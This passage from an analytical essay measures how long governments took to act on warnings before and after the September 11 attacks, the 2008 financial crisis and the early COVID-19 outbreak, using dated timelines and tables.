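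The slow response reflected a judgement that the threat was limited in scale. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The Commission could find no national polling organisation that had asked about terrorism in a major survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001. When Clarke asked the principals, in a note to Rice on 4 September, to imagine American deaths, even he wrote of hundreds rather than thousands. The CIA also had organisational problems. Reuters' *Declassified 9/11 documents show bitter dispute between CIA officials* (2015) describes a report by the agency's inspector general, which found that the agency had neither a comprehensive strategy against al Qaeda nor adequate resources for one.

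### The brief of 6 August

Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on 6 August, 36 days before the attacks, with an item in the President's Daily Brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the country. Two CIA analysts who worked on it saw it as a chance to say that the threat at home was current and serious.

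Bush told the 9/11 Commission that the item was historical. He said he already knew al Qaeda was dangerous, as the item stated, and was heartened that the FBI had about 70 related investigations under way. Saylor Academy's *Memo Example*, a teaching text, criticises the document's findings as "not actionable at all" because they do not say when, where or how bin Laden would attack.

Most of the text covers events between 1993 and 1999, which supports Bush's description, but two passages were current. The FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including recent surveillance of federal buildings in New York. The CIA and the FBI were still investigating the May call to the embassy. Neither passage gave a target or a date, and Bush recalled Rice telling him that officials had already looked into the surveillance.

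The item was also one of many that Bush received. He got a brief six mornings a week, each with six to eight short articles, according to WABE's *Sept. 11 Revealed The Importance And Limits Of The President's Daily Briefing*. That makes roughly 1,000 to 1,400 articles from the inauguration to 6 August, of which the 36 on al Qaeda were about 3%. Bush saw about one of these a week, which gives a very different impression from reading all 36 together.

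No warning specified the place, the method and the date, and the Commission says much the same. This explains why nobody evacuated the World Trade Center, but not why so little was done. A vague warning can justify a small step, and asking the FBI what its 70 investigations had found would have taken little effort. The Commission found that nobody called a National Security Council meeting in response to the August item. It also found no sign that Bush and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an al Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September. The day after the August item, a wider group of officials received a version without the references to hijackings, the New York buildings, the embassy call or the FBI investigations.

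Some useful measures were possible without knowing the plot. The Commission lists several that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested, such as stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists and searches of passengers flagged by the airlines' computer system. On 11 September that system flagged eight of the nineteen hijackers, and an airline employee picked out two more. Under the rules at the time, being flagged affected only how their checked bags were handled.

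### Two searches in August

In late August officials had two leads that were closer to the plot than anything in the daily briefs. One concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who had paid to train on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota. The FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying a visa. The agents suspected a planned hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence too weak to seek a warrant. On 23 August George Tenet, the CIA director, received a briefing on the case, titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet saw no link to al Qaeda and left the case to the FBI.

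On 21 August the FBI's representative in London asked the British government in writing for information about Moussaoui. The British had many other terrorism inquiries and did not treat the request as a priority. The FBI asked again on 11 September, after the attacks, and two days later the British passed on new intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp. The 9/11 Commission believed that this information would have ended the dispute over the search if it had come in August.

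The FBI waited three weeks for an answer that took two days once the request was urgent. Some of the difference may be luck, since the British received the key intelligence only on 13 September. But they had also ordered their own collectors to look for it, which they could have done in August. This part of the delay came from the priority given to the request, not from the system itself.

The other lead concerned Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the future hijackers. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had a US visa, but it did not put him on the State Department's watchlist. On 21 August 2001 an FBI analyst working at the CIA learned from an old cable that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The next day the immigration service confirmed that Mihdhar had re-entered the country on 4 July.

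Both men were on the watchlist by 24 August. On 28 August FBI headquarters sent its New York office a request to find Mihdhar and marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days, until 27 September. The office assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The Commission thought a larger search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, but that investigators would have needed luck as well as skill. Finding them might not have stopped the attacks, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped before when operatives failed to enter the country.

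### After the attacks

The first aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and the second at 9:03. The New York air traffic centre closed its airspace at 9:05, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). Under the rules, military help with a hijacking required approval from the office of the defence secretary. General Larry Arnold told a subordinate to launch the fighters and said they would "get permission later". The fighters took off at 8:53 with no target. The military had received nine minutes' notice before the first crash, the most it had for any of the four aircraft. Even skipping the approval did not save enough time.

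Most of the dates below come from the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*. The authorisation of force (Public Law 107-40) and the airport security law (Public Law 107-71) are dated by when Bush signed them.

| Measure | Date in 2001 | Days after the attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government grounds all non-emergency civilian aircraft | 11 September | 0 |
| Airports start to reopen under improvised security standards | 13 September | 2 |
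| Bush gives orders for the first stage of the war | 17 September | 6 |
| Authorisation for the use of military force becomes law | 18 September | 7 |
| Bush announces a White House post for homeland security | 20 September | 9 |
| Strikes on Afghanistan begin | 7 October | 26 |
| Patriot Act becomes law | 26 October | 45 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act becomes law | 19 November | 69 |

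The first strikes would probably have come later without work done before the attacks. On the evening of 11 September the deputies returned to the directive they had worked on over the summer, and the plan for Afghanistan drew on one the Pentagon had begun in November 2000.

In other cases the attacks changed what people were willing to do. Washington had pressed Pakistan for years to turn against the Taliban. In June Clarke had unsuccessfully urged Hadley to present Pakistan right away with the demands the United States would certainly make after an attack. On 13 September Armitage gave Pakistani officials seven demands, and President Musharraf accepted all of them within a day. The Patriot Act removed legal barriers between intelligence officers and criminal investigators that the Justice Department had reaffirmed in August.

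Acting quickly also caused harm. Immigration officers arrested 768 foreigners in connection with the investigation, and clearing them of links to terrorism took an average of about 80 days. The Justice Department's inspector general later found significant problems in their treatment.

### The length of the delay

Grounding aircraft protected the country from further hijackings that day, but it did nothing to al Qaeda. The best date for decisive action is therefore 17 September, when Bush gave the orders for war. The start of the strikes on 7 October is a reasonable alternative if the count runs to when the orders took effect.

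| Start of the count | Days to the attacks | Days to the war orders | Days to the first strikes | Share of the time to the war orders that came after the attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily brief on attacks inside the US, 3 July 1998 | 1,166 | 1,172 | 1,192 | 0.5% |
| Daily brief on a hijacking, 4 December 1998 | 1,012 | 1,018 | 1,038 | 0.6% |
| Clarke's request for a meeting, 25 January 2001 | 229 | 235 | 255 | 2.6% |
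| Clarke's note on an attack in July, 28 June 2001 | 75 | 81 | 101 | 7% |
| Daily brief on an attack in the US, 6 August 2001 | 36 | 42 | 62 | 14% |

The central estimate of the warning-to-action time is 235 days, with a range of 42 to 1,192, and the trigger-to-action time is 6 days. The memo of 25 January is the best starting point because it reached an official who could call the meeting and contained requests for particular decisions. It came early enough to help against al Qaeda in general, though not against this plot. The 1998 dates are weaker starting points because those briefs went to the previous president, Clinton, who did respond to al Qaeda that August with missile strikes on Afghanistan. The strikes did not change the course of events.

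Most of the delay came before the attacks, whichever start date is used. The majority is much smaller when counting from 6 August to the first US strikes on Afghanistan, with 36 of the 62 days falling before the attacks and 26 after.

Protecting airliners at home was a separate problem with a shorter deadline. The government had 75 days between Clarke's note of 28 June and the attacks. Even under intense public pressure after the attacks, Congress and the president took 69 days to enact an airport security law. At that pace, a law begun on 28 June would have passed on 5 September, leaving six days to implement it. By contrast, the government needed two days to improvise the standards that let airports reopen.

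## The housing bubble and the financial crisis of 2008

Unlike the September 11 plot, the American housing boom happened in public. Newspapers reported house prices, and lenders advertised the loans that later went bad. Many of these were subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. Banks bundled mortgages into securities (a process called securitisation), sold them to investors around the world, and often kept some themselves. House prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell. Borrowers defaulted, the securities lost value, and lenders could no longer tell which financial firms were safe. On 15 September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a panic followed. About four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure by January 2011, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009, published its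 report.

### What the warnings predicted

Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) from 1997 to 2005, was among the first people in power to worry about subprime lending. He testified about it to a House committee on 24 May 2000 in *Predatory Lending Practices* (Gramlich, 2000). The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2007 that, around the time of his testimony, he had proposed that Fed examiners inspect the mortgage companies owned by banks' parent companies. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, opposed the idea. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Interview with Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), Gramlich called it the one big consumer measure he had not got past Greenspan.

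In 2000, Gramlich was worried about harm to borrowers and did not predict a banking crisis. He also doubted that his proposal would have prevented one, because independent lenders beyond the Fed's legal authority made more than half of the loans. "I don't think there's a huge amount we could have done about that," he said in the interview on 8 August 2007, the day before credit markets froze.

The FBI warned about mortgage fraud on 17 September 2004, according to the archive of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Credit Writedowns' *FBI warns of mortgage fraud ‘epidemic’* (2010) reproduces the news report, in which Chris Swecker, head of the bureau's criminal division, said that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic" and could cost financial institutions billions of dollars. He compared the possible damage to that of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, in which many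 local mortgage lenders failed, but said the FBI thought it could prevent another such crisis.

Later accounts tend to leave out the reassurance. The former bank regulator William Black, in *Testimony before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Black, 2010), said that the FBI had warned that the epidemic "would cause" a crisis if nobody contained it. The figures in 2004 were also much smaller than the eventual losses. The Los Angeles Times' *Mortgage Fraud Surges Since 2001, FBI Reports* put potential losses in recent cases at about $3 billion. Black cites a 2009 International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of $2.7 trillion in losses on assets originated in the United States, about 900 times as much. The $3 billion figure covers only cases in which prosecutors had brought charges, so it was not a forecast, but it indicates the scale of the problem presented to Swecker's listeners.

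The economist Robert Shiller added a chapter on housing to the second edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, published in 2005. He warned that falling house prices could bankrupt many households and then financial institutions, and might bring on a worldwide recession, which is close to what happened. In their 2003 paper *Is There a Bubble in the Housing Market?*, Karl Case and Shiller had found signs of a bubble in some cities but considered a nationwide fall in real house prices unlikely. Somebody compiling a chronology from titles could easily date the warning two years too early.

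Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, came closest to describing how the banks would get into trouble. On 27 August 2005 he presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that financial managers' pay encouraged them to copy one another and to take risks that bring a steady profit in most years and an occasional enormous loss. He warned that banks had kept some of these risks, and that if the losses came, banks might stop lending to each other and a full-blown financial crisis could follow. He suggested requiring managers to keep some of their pay invested in what they managed, so that they would share in later losses.

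Greenspan and many of the world's central bankers were at the conference, so this warning reached people with the power to act. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference that he found the warning's premise largely misguided. Rajan did not single out American mortgages as the likely source of the losses or say when the losses would come.

Gramlich warned of bad loans, Shiller of falling house prices, and Rajan of a freeze in lending between banks. Each was right about one part of the crisis, and an official would have had to combine all three warnings to foresee it. But the people who listened to Gramlich on consumer protection were mostly not the ones who listened to Rajan on bankers' pay.

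### Rules that came after the loans

The Fed took small steps to address Gramlich's concerns. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 gave it power to restrict abusive mortgages. National Mortgage News' *Gramlich Explains Fed HOEPA Move* reports the Fed's estimate that new rules, which took effect in October 2002, would raise the share of subprime loans protected by the law from 9% to 26%. One change lowered the interest rate threshold for protection by two percentage points. Gramlich recalled that lenders then cut their rates by two points and that the change had little other effect. He was prouder of a rule that nearly ended the sale of a costly type of credit insurance to borrowers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Final Report, Chapter 6* describes the Fed's revisions as minimal.

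By early 2004 the Fed had also begun new examinations of the companies Gramlich had wanted to inspect, according to National Mortgage News' *Fed Eyes Holding Company Subprime Lending*. These examinations presumably fell well short of his proposal, since in 2007 he still described it as having failed.

The FBI had few people working on mortgage fraud. Colgrass (2008), in *Subprime Crime Wave Floods FBI Casebook*, summarises a New York Times report that 15 of the FBI's 13,000 agents were assigned to it at the time of Swecker's warning. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI saw threat of loan crisis* gives about 100 in 2007 and 200 in 2008. It also reports that the number had fallen by 2007, which is inconsistent with an earlier figure of 15, so the two newspapers probably counted different things. All of these figures are far below the roughly 1,000 agents who had worked on bank fraud during the savings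 and loan crisis.

Part of the reason was that the response to September 11 left the FBI less able to act on Swecker's warning. At about the time he gave it, the bureau was moving agents from criminal investigations to counterterrorism, which affected about 2,500 agents. A post on the finance blog Calculated Risk, *NY Times* (2008), quotes the newspaper's finding that the bureau repeatedly asked for more agents for other work, but that each year the administration approved none for financial crimes.

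More FBI agents probably wouldn't have changed much. In *Letter to the Editor Regarding the Mortgage Crisis* (FBI, 2008), a senior official wrote that the bureau had arrested 1,000 suspects since 2004 and that fraud was a side effect of the crisis, not its root cause. The bureau was defending itself, but it was right that police cannot set lending standards.

On 20 December 2005 the bank regulators proposed guidance on mortgages that let borrowers pay only the interest, or even less, in the early years. They told banks to check whether borrowers could afford the full payments that came later. The final version followed on 29 September 2006, 283 days after the proposal, and separate guidance on subprime loans came in June 2007. Neither set of guidance bound the independent lenders. The Fed did not use the 1994 law to issue binding rules for all mortgage lenders until 14 July 2008. Those rules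 forbade lenders to make high-cost loans without considering whether the borrower could repay, and most of them took effect in October 2009.

By then the loans that caused the damage were several years old. Swagel (2009), who was the Treasury's chief economic official, gives an account of these years in *The Financial Crisis*. Subprime loans from 2005, 2006 and early 2007 defaulted far more often than earlier ones, often within months, which pointed to careless lending. To prevent most of those loans, strict rules had to be in force by about the beginning of 2005, 106 days after the FBI's warning and eight months before Rajan's. The binding rules of 2008 took 209 days just to get from proposal to adoption, so of the dated warnings, only Gramlich's left enough time for rules on lending.

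Regulators could have taken other measures later and still helped. Requiring banks to hold more capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before a bank fails) would have been useful at any time up to 2007. The rules of July 2008 came too late, because private subprime lending had largely disappeared the year before.

### A rescue plan that had to wait

The Treasury prepared for a financial crisis but did not expect the one that came. When Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in the summer of 2006, he told his staff to get ready for a financial shock, because credit had been easy for so long that many firms had stopped preparing for one. The staff considered terrorist attacks, hedge fund losses and the failure of a large bank. In May 2007 they forecast that foreclosures would peak in 2008 and then subside, but their model left out how careless recent lending had been. Staff at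 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, pointed out the omission. They had already reported, correctly, that the housing market was getting worse and would hurt the banks.

Senior officials were also slow to believe the warnings. In the summer of 2007, Paulson and Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission expressed comfort about the capital of the big investment banks days before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008.

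Bear Stearns ran out of money on Friday 14 March. By Sunday evening JPMorgan had agreed to buy it, with the Fed carrying most of the risk on about $30 billion of Bear's doubtful assets. The Fed used existing powers, so it needed no vote in Congress. The rescue stopped one failure from spreading, but left the other banks with the same bad mortgages and too little capital.

In the following weeks Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse. (A discussion draft from Brookings (2018) says that Paulson asked for this work in February, before Bear Stearns collapsed, while Swagel places it afterwards.) They called the plan "Break the Glass", after the fire alarms that people use only in an emergency. It listed four options:

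- buy the bad mortgage securities from the banks
- insure those securities
- buy shares in the banks, which would give them capital directly
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

They envisaged a $500 billion fund, based on an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. Paulson took both men to Bernanke's office in April to discuss the plan, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

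All four options required new legislation, and the Treasury did not ask for it. The economy was still growing, and the government was just starting to send tax rebates to support it. Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would give the Treasury secretary such a fund in those conditions. He thought Paulson and Bernanke would first have to announce that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and "by then it could well be too late".

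Swagel acknowledges that an account like his will look self-serving, and it is convenient to blame Congress by saying it would have refused a plan that nobody asked it to pass. The Treasury was also less alarmed than the memo suggests. It believed that the Fed's new loans to investment banks had removed the risk of another sudden collapse, and conditions seemed to improve for several months in the spring. But Congress at first rejected the plan even after Lehman had failed, which supports his judgement.

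Congress acted quickly on the tax rebates, passing them in February 2008, about six weeks after the administration proposed them. Sending cheques to households is popular, unlike giving money to banks.

Congress strengthened the regulation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only after they were visibly in trouble. These two government-chartered companies bought or guaranteed mortgages, and had debts and guarantees of about $5 trillion. Commentators such as Peter Wallison had warned for years that their failure could endanger the whole financial system. In the autumn of 2006, Paulson failed to persuade Congress to give their regulator more power. On 13 July 2008, as their share prices fell, he asked for that power again, along with permission to lend them money and buy their shares. Congress agreed in 17 days. The reform might have restrained the companies in 2006, but by 2008 it was too late.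 An analysis in August found both deeply insolvent, and the government took them over on 7 September.

### Five weeks in the autumn

Eight days after that takeover, Lehman failed. The Treasury had not expected the worst consequence, a run on money market funds, which savers considered as safe as bank accounts. One large fund had lent money to Lehman and could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds in two weeks. The funds had been lending to ordinary companies, some of which told the Treasury that they might be unable to pay their staff.

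| Measure | Date in 2008 | Days after Lehman's bankruptcy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed makes an emergency loan to the insurer AIG | 16 September | 1 |
| Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for a rescue fund | 18 September | 3 |
| Treasury guarantees money market funds | 19 September | 4 |
| Treasury sends Congress a three-page request for $700 billion | 20 September | 5 |
| House of Representatives rejects the bill, 228 to 205 | 29 September | 14 |
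| House passes an amended bill and President Bush signs it | 3 October | 18 |
| Treasury announces that it will buy shares in banks | 14 October | 29 |
| Treasury makes the first share purchases | 28 October | 43 |

The steps that needed no vote took one to four days. The law took 15 days from the first request, which is very fast for $700 billion. American share prices fell almost 9% on the day the House rejected the bill, and four days later enough members had changed their votes to pass it.

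The panic continued after Bush signed the law. Banks charged each other even more for loans in the days that followed, and the Dow Jones index of share prices fell 18% in the following week. Paulson had meant to use the money to buy mortgage securities, the first option in the spring memo. He switched to the third, buying shares in banks, because it would strengthen them faster. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008), finished on 9 October, urged that step and noted a newspaper report that the Treasury was considering it. On 14 October the Treasury announced the purchases, and the FDIC offered to guarantee new bank debt.

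Swagel is certain that Congress would have refused if the Treasury had proposed in September to start by buying bank shares, because House Republicans would not have voted for what looked like nationalising the banks. The law was nevertheless worded broadly enough to allow such purchases. The memo saved time because the Treasury had already worked through the alternatives, but it could not shorten the wait for legal authority.

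Asking for the money so late also did harm. To get it, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell Congress and the public that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel thinks this alarm, and seeing Congress vote the plan down, must have contributed to the sudden fall in spending that followed, though he leaves open how much. According to another draft from Brookings (2018), output shrank at an annual rate of 8% in the last quarter of 2008, and the country lost over 700,000 jobs in January 2009.

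### From the first alarm to the rescue

The best date for decisive action is 14 October. The measures announced that day dealt with the banks' lack of capital, and Swagel credits them with eventually helping to steady the financial system. The bailout law of 3 October is a reasonable alternative. If the criterion is the end of the panic, the date would be in early 2009.

| Start of the count | Days to Lehman's bankruptcy | Days to the bailout law | Days to the bank share purchases | Share of the time to the share purchases that came after Lehman |
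| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gramlich's testimony, 24 May 2000 | 3,036 | 3,054 | 3,065 | 0.9% |
| FBI warning, 17 September 2004 | 1,459 | 1,477 | 1,488 | 1.9% |
| Rajan's paper, 27 August 2005 | 1,115 | 1,133 | 1,144 | 2.5% |
| Regulators' draft guidance, 20 December 2005 | 1,000 | 1,018 | 1,029 | 2.8% |
| Credit markets freeze, 9 August 2007 | 403 | 421 | 432 | 6.7% |
| Bear Stearns collapses, 14 March 2008 | 185 | 203 | 214 | 14% |

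(The share purchases here are the announcement of 14 October.)

The central estimate of the warning-to-action time is 1,144 days, a little over three years, with a range of 214 to 3,065. The trigger-to-action time is 29 days. Rajan's paper is the best starting point because it described a crisis of the banking system, suggested a remedy and reached the officials responsible. Some readers may find it too general, but starting instead from the regulators' draft guidance four months later, in which officials with the power to act described a danger in mortgage lending, shortens the total by only a tenth. The share of the delay that came after the trigger is 2.5%, almost the same as the central figure for September 11, but the dates behind both figures are imprecise enough that the match is partly luck.

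Choosing Lehman as the trigger event is harder to defend than choosing the attacks of 2001. The harm was already visible in August 2007, when investors stopped buying the short-term debt that financed mortgage securities, and again when Bear Stearns collapsed. Neither event fits the definition of a trigger, because neither made it politically impossible to do nothing. The time from trigger to action is therefore short partly because an event counts as the trigger only if it makes governments act. The government put capital into the banks 432 days after the first visible harm.

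### Whether the crisis was avoidable

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It found that bankers and officials "ignored or discounted" many warning signs, including the rapid growth in risky lending and widespread reports of abusive loans. Its main example is the Fed, which could have set prudent standards for mortgages and did not. The commission also rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked power. It found that they had a good deal of power they chose not to use and could have asked for more where they had too little.

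Gramlich thought most of the problem lay beyond the Fed's reach, but he and the commission were referring to different powers. He meant the power to send examiners into independent lenders, which the Fed did not have. The commission meant the power to write rules for all lenders, which the Fed had held since 1994 but did not use until July 2008. Gramlich suggested in the interview that the 1994 law could help with subprime loans. Because the Fed already had authority over lending standards, the delay in acting on them came at the stage of belief. The delay in rescuing the banks came largely at the stage of authorisation.

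The commission's six Democratic appointees voted for its report, and all four Republican appointees dissented (*Sizing Up the FCIC Report Five Years Later*, Pollock, 2016). Three of the dissenters wrote *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas), which lists ten causes, starting with a large inflow of cheap credit from China and the oil-exporting countries. They mainly object that Britain, Spain, Ireland, France and Australia had housing bubbles too, and that large banks failed in European countries with stricter regulation than the United States. If stricter rules didn't save those banks, the majority had no good reason to say they would have saved American ones.

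That is a strong argument against blaming American regulation for the whole crisis, but a weaker argument that the American part was unavoidable. A worldwide supply of cheap credit can explain why house prices rose in many countries, but not why American lenders stopped checking whether borrowers could pay. One contributor to Pollock's collection notes that Canada came through relatively well. Better lending rules would probably have made the American losses smaller, though nobody can show that they would have prevented a panic.

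Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed government housing policy, especially the pressure on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support loans to poorer buyers. He and the majority agreed that the government had caused much of the damage, but he wanted less intervention in housing and the majority wanted more regulation. An official in 2005 who took both camps' warnings seriously would have had trouble deciding what to do.

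### What insiders believed

A warning looks more credible in retrospect if the people closest to the danger privately agreed with it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised as early as September 2004, the month of the FBI's warning, that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences" (quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report*, 2011). The commission's *FCIC Final Report, Chapter 9* says that many people in the business understood, and regulators at least suspected, that the mortgages would not perform as advertised.

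A few firms acted on such knowledge. In October 2006 staff at JPMorgan noticed more missed payments on its subprime loans. Senior managers checked, found that competitors were doing no better and ordered the investment bank to get rid of its subprime holdings. Goldman Sachs became more cautious in December after unexpected losses on mortgages. Both reacted months before the Treasury's mistaken forecast of May 2007, and both had current information on the quality of the loans, which the Treasury's model lacked.

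*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), by Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, used home purchases and sales to test whether people in the business generally expected a crash. It compared 400 mid-level managers who worked in securitisation, mostly drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, with two other well-paid groups: financial analysts who covered companies unrelated to housing, and lawyers who did not specialise in property. A manager who expected prices to collapse had good reason to sell, or at least to avoid buying a second home or moving to a bigger one.

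On average, the managers were no better than the lawyers and analysts at selling before the fall, and no more cautious about buying. Some managers, particularly in Southern California, bought more property in the years just before the crash. Homes are an imperfect test of what the managers expected, because people live in them and may stay even if they expect to lose money. But the other two groups had the same reasons to stay, and a reluctance to move can hardly explain buying a second home in 2005. The sample also leaves out chief executives, who could have known more.

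In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen suggest how people could know that the loans were bad and still buy houses. As long as prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up with the payments can sell the house or take out a new loan, and the lender gets its money back. Bad loans cause large losses only when prices fall. Foote and his co-authors argue that investors understood this well but thought a large fall very unlikely.

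Their best evidence comes from August 2005, the month of Rajan's paper, when analysts at Lehman Brothers produced a set of forecasts for a typical pool of subprime loans.

| Lehman's scenario for house prices | Probability | Expected losses on the loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year | 50% | 5.6% |
| No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
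| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts saw that if house prices fell, losses would be three times what they considered most likely, but they gave that outcome a one in twenty chance. Their meltdown scenario amounted to a fall of about 14%, while American house prices eventually fell by more than a quarter on the best-known national index.

All three economists worked for Federal Reserve banks, and mistaken optimism reflects better on regulators than ignored warnings do. But Lehman's figures predate the crash, and Lehman failed because it relied on them. Foote, Gerardi and Willen also point out that mortgage insiders suffered some of the largest losses and outsiders made some of the largest profits, the opposite of what one would expect if the insiders had known what was coming.

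Officials who dismissed Shiller or Rajan in 2005 therefore shared a belief on which others had staked their firms, and often their own homes. That makes their disbelief easier to understand, but it doesn't fully excuse their inaction. Under the cost-loss rule, even Lehman's 5% probability could justify cheap precautions against a large enough loss, and asking lenders to check a borrower's income was fairly cheap. Rajan's paper helps explain why the bankers themselves did not take such precautions. A manager who earned a bonus in each of the nineteen good years out of twenty could do very well by ignoring the risk of a bad year.

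## COVID-19 from December 2019 to March 2020

The warning about COVID-19 reached most of the world's governments within a month, whereas the warnings about American housing came from different people over several years and few officials heard all of them. Of the three crises, the pandemic allows the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because governments started with similar information at about the same time and then acted weeks apart. By the end of 2020, Taiwan, with about 24 million people, had recorded seven deaths from the disease and South Korea about 900, while the United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000 and the United States about 350,000.

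### The signals everyone received

On 31 December 2019, the health authorities in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million, announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. Specialists abroad noticed almost immediately. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* begins with an alert of 2 January on ProMED, a service that health workers use to follow emerging diseases. More signals that any government could see followed.

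| Date | Signal | Days after 31 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December | Wuhan announces a cluster of pneumonia cases | 0 |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 11 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 13 |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads from person to person | 20 |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan | 23 |
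| 30 January | World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 9 March | Italy extends its lockdown to the whole country | 69 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 71 |

Some of the delay happened inside China before 20 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, whose review WHO's member states had requested, reported in *COVID-19* (2021) that doctors in Wuhan quickly spotted the unusual cases in late December. On 3 January police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues in a private chat group. A laboratory in Shanghai had the genetic sequence by 5 January but did not publish it until 11 January.

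On 14 January WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. But that same day the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, a related disease that had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The Associated Press reported his remarks from internal documents in *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* (2020). The public learned of person-to-person spread on 20 January, six days after he spoke.

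In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had imposed its restrictions one week earlier, 86% fewer with two weeks and 95% fewer with three. The three-week figure is of little practical use, since acting that early would have meant closing cities at the beginning of January over a few dozen cases of pneumonia. Acting one week earlier was more realistic, because by 16 January officials in Beijing already knew enough to be alarmed.

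Other governments could not act on information China had not shared, so that part of the delay was not their fault. The Independent Panel thought WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January, about a week sooner than it did (Common Dreams, 2021). WHO's emergency committee met that day but could not agree. The extra week probably made little difference. The panel found that too many countries took a "wait and see" approach for a month after the declaration, and there is no obvious reason why they would have waited less if it had come sooner.

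The panel also criticised governments for ignoring years of warnings that a pandemic was inevitable. Governments could not tell from those warnings which virus would cause it or in what year, much as the United States knew of Japan's ambitions before Pearl Harbor but not the target. The warnings were a good reason to stockpile masks and test laboratories' readiness, but not to close borders.

### First measures and decisive measures

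On 31 December Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and signs of pneumonia before letting them off. Comparisons with Britain are fairer when they match measures of the same kind. Taiwan's checks were a first measure, like the monitoring of flights from Wuhan that Britain started in January. The British lockdown, which came 83 days after Taiwan's checks began, was a decisive measure.

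| Government | First checks on arrivals from Wuhan | Days after 31 December | Decisive measure | Days after 31 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 31 December | 0 | Bars residents of mainland China, 6 February | 37 |
| South Korea | 3 January | 3 | Approves the first commercial test, 4 February | 35 |
| United States | 17 January | 17 | Declares a national emergency, 13 March | 73 |
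| United Kingdom | 22 January | 22 | Orders a lockdown, 23 March | 83 |

All four governments had taken a first step by 22 January, with the slowest acting 22 days after the fastest. The gap between the fastest and slowest to take decisive action was more than twice as long. Britain and the United States noticed the danger fairly early but did little for several weeks.

The dates of the decisive measures are open to argument. Taiwan's success came from many orders. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) lists at least 124 measures in the five weeks from 20 January, including limits on mask exports and a link between travel and health insurance records that let doctors see where a patient had been. Dating decisive action to the ban of 6 February makes Taiwan look slower than it probably was. The American declaration released money and relaxed rules for hospitals, but it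 closed nothing, and state governors ordered most of the restrictions. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, 79 days after the announcement from Wuhan. A modelling study, *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, uses 13 March for the United States but 20 March for Britain, when schools and public places there began to close.

The flight checks may have achieved little directly, because officials looking for fever miss infected people who feel well. The checks probably helped mainly by putting the health service on alert. Taiwan confirmed its first case on 21 January, in a woman who had reported her symptoms to airport staff when she returned from Wuhan.

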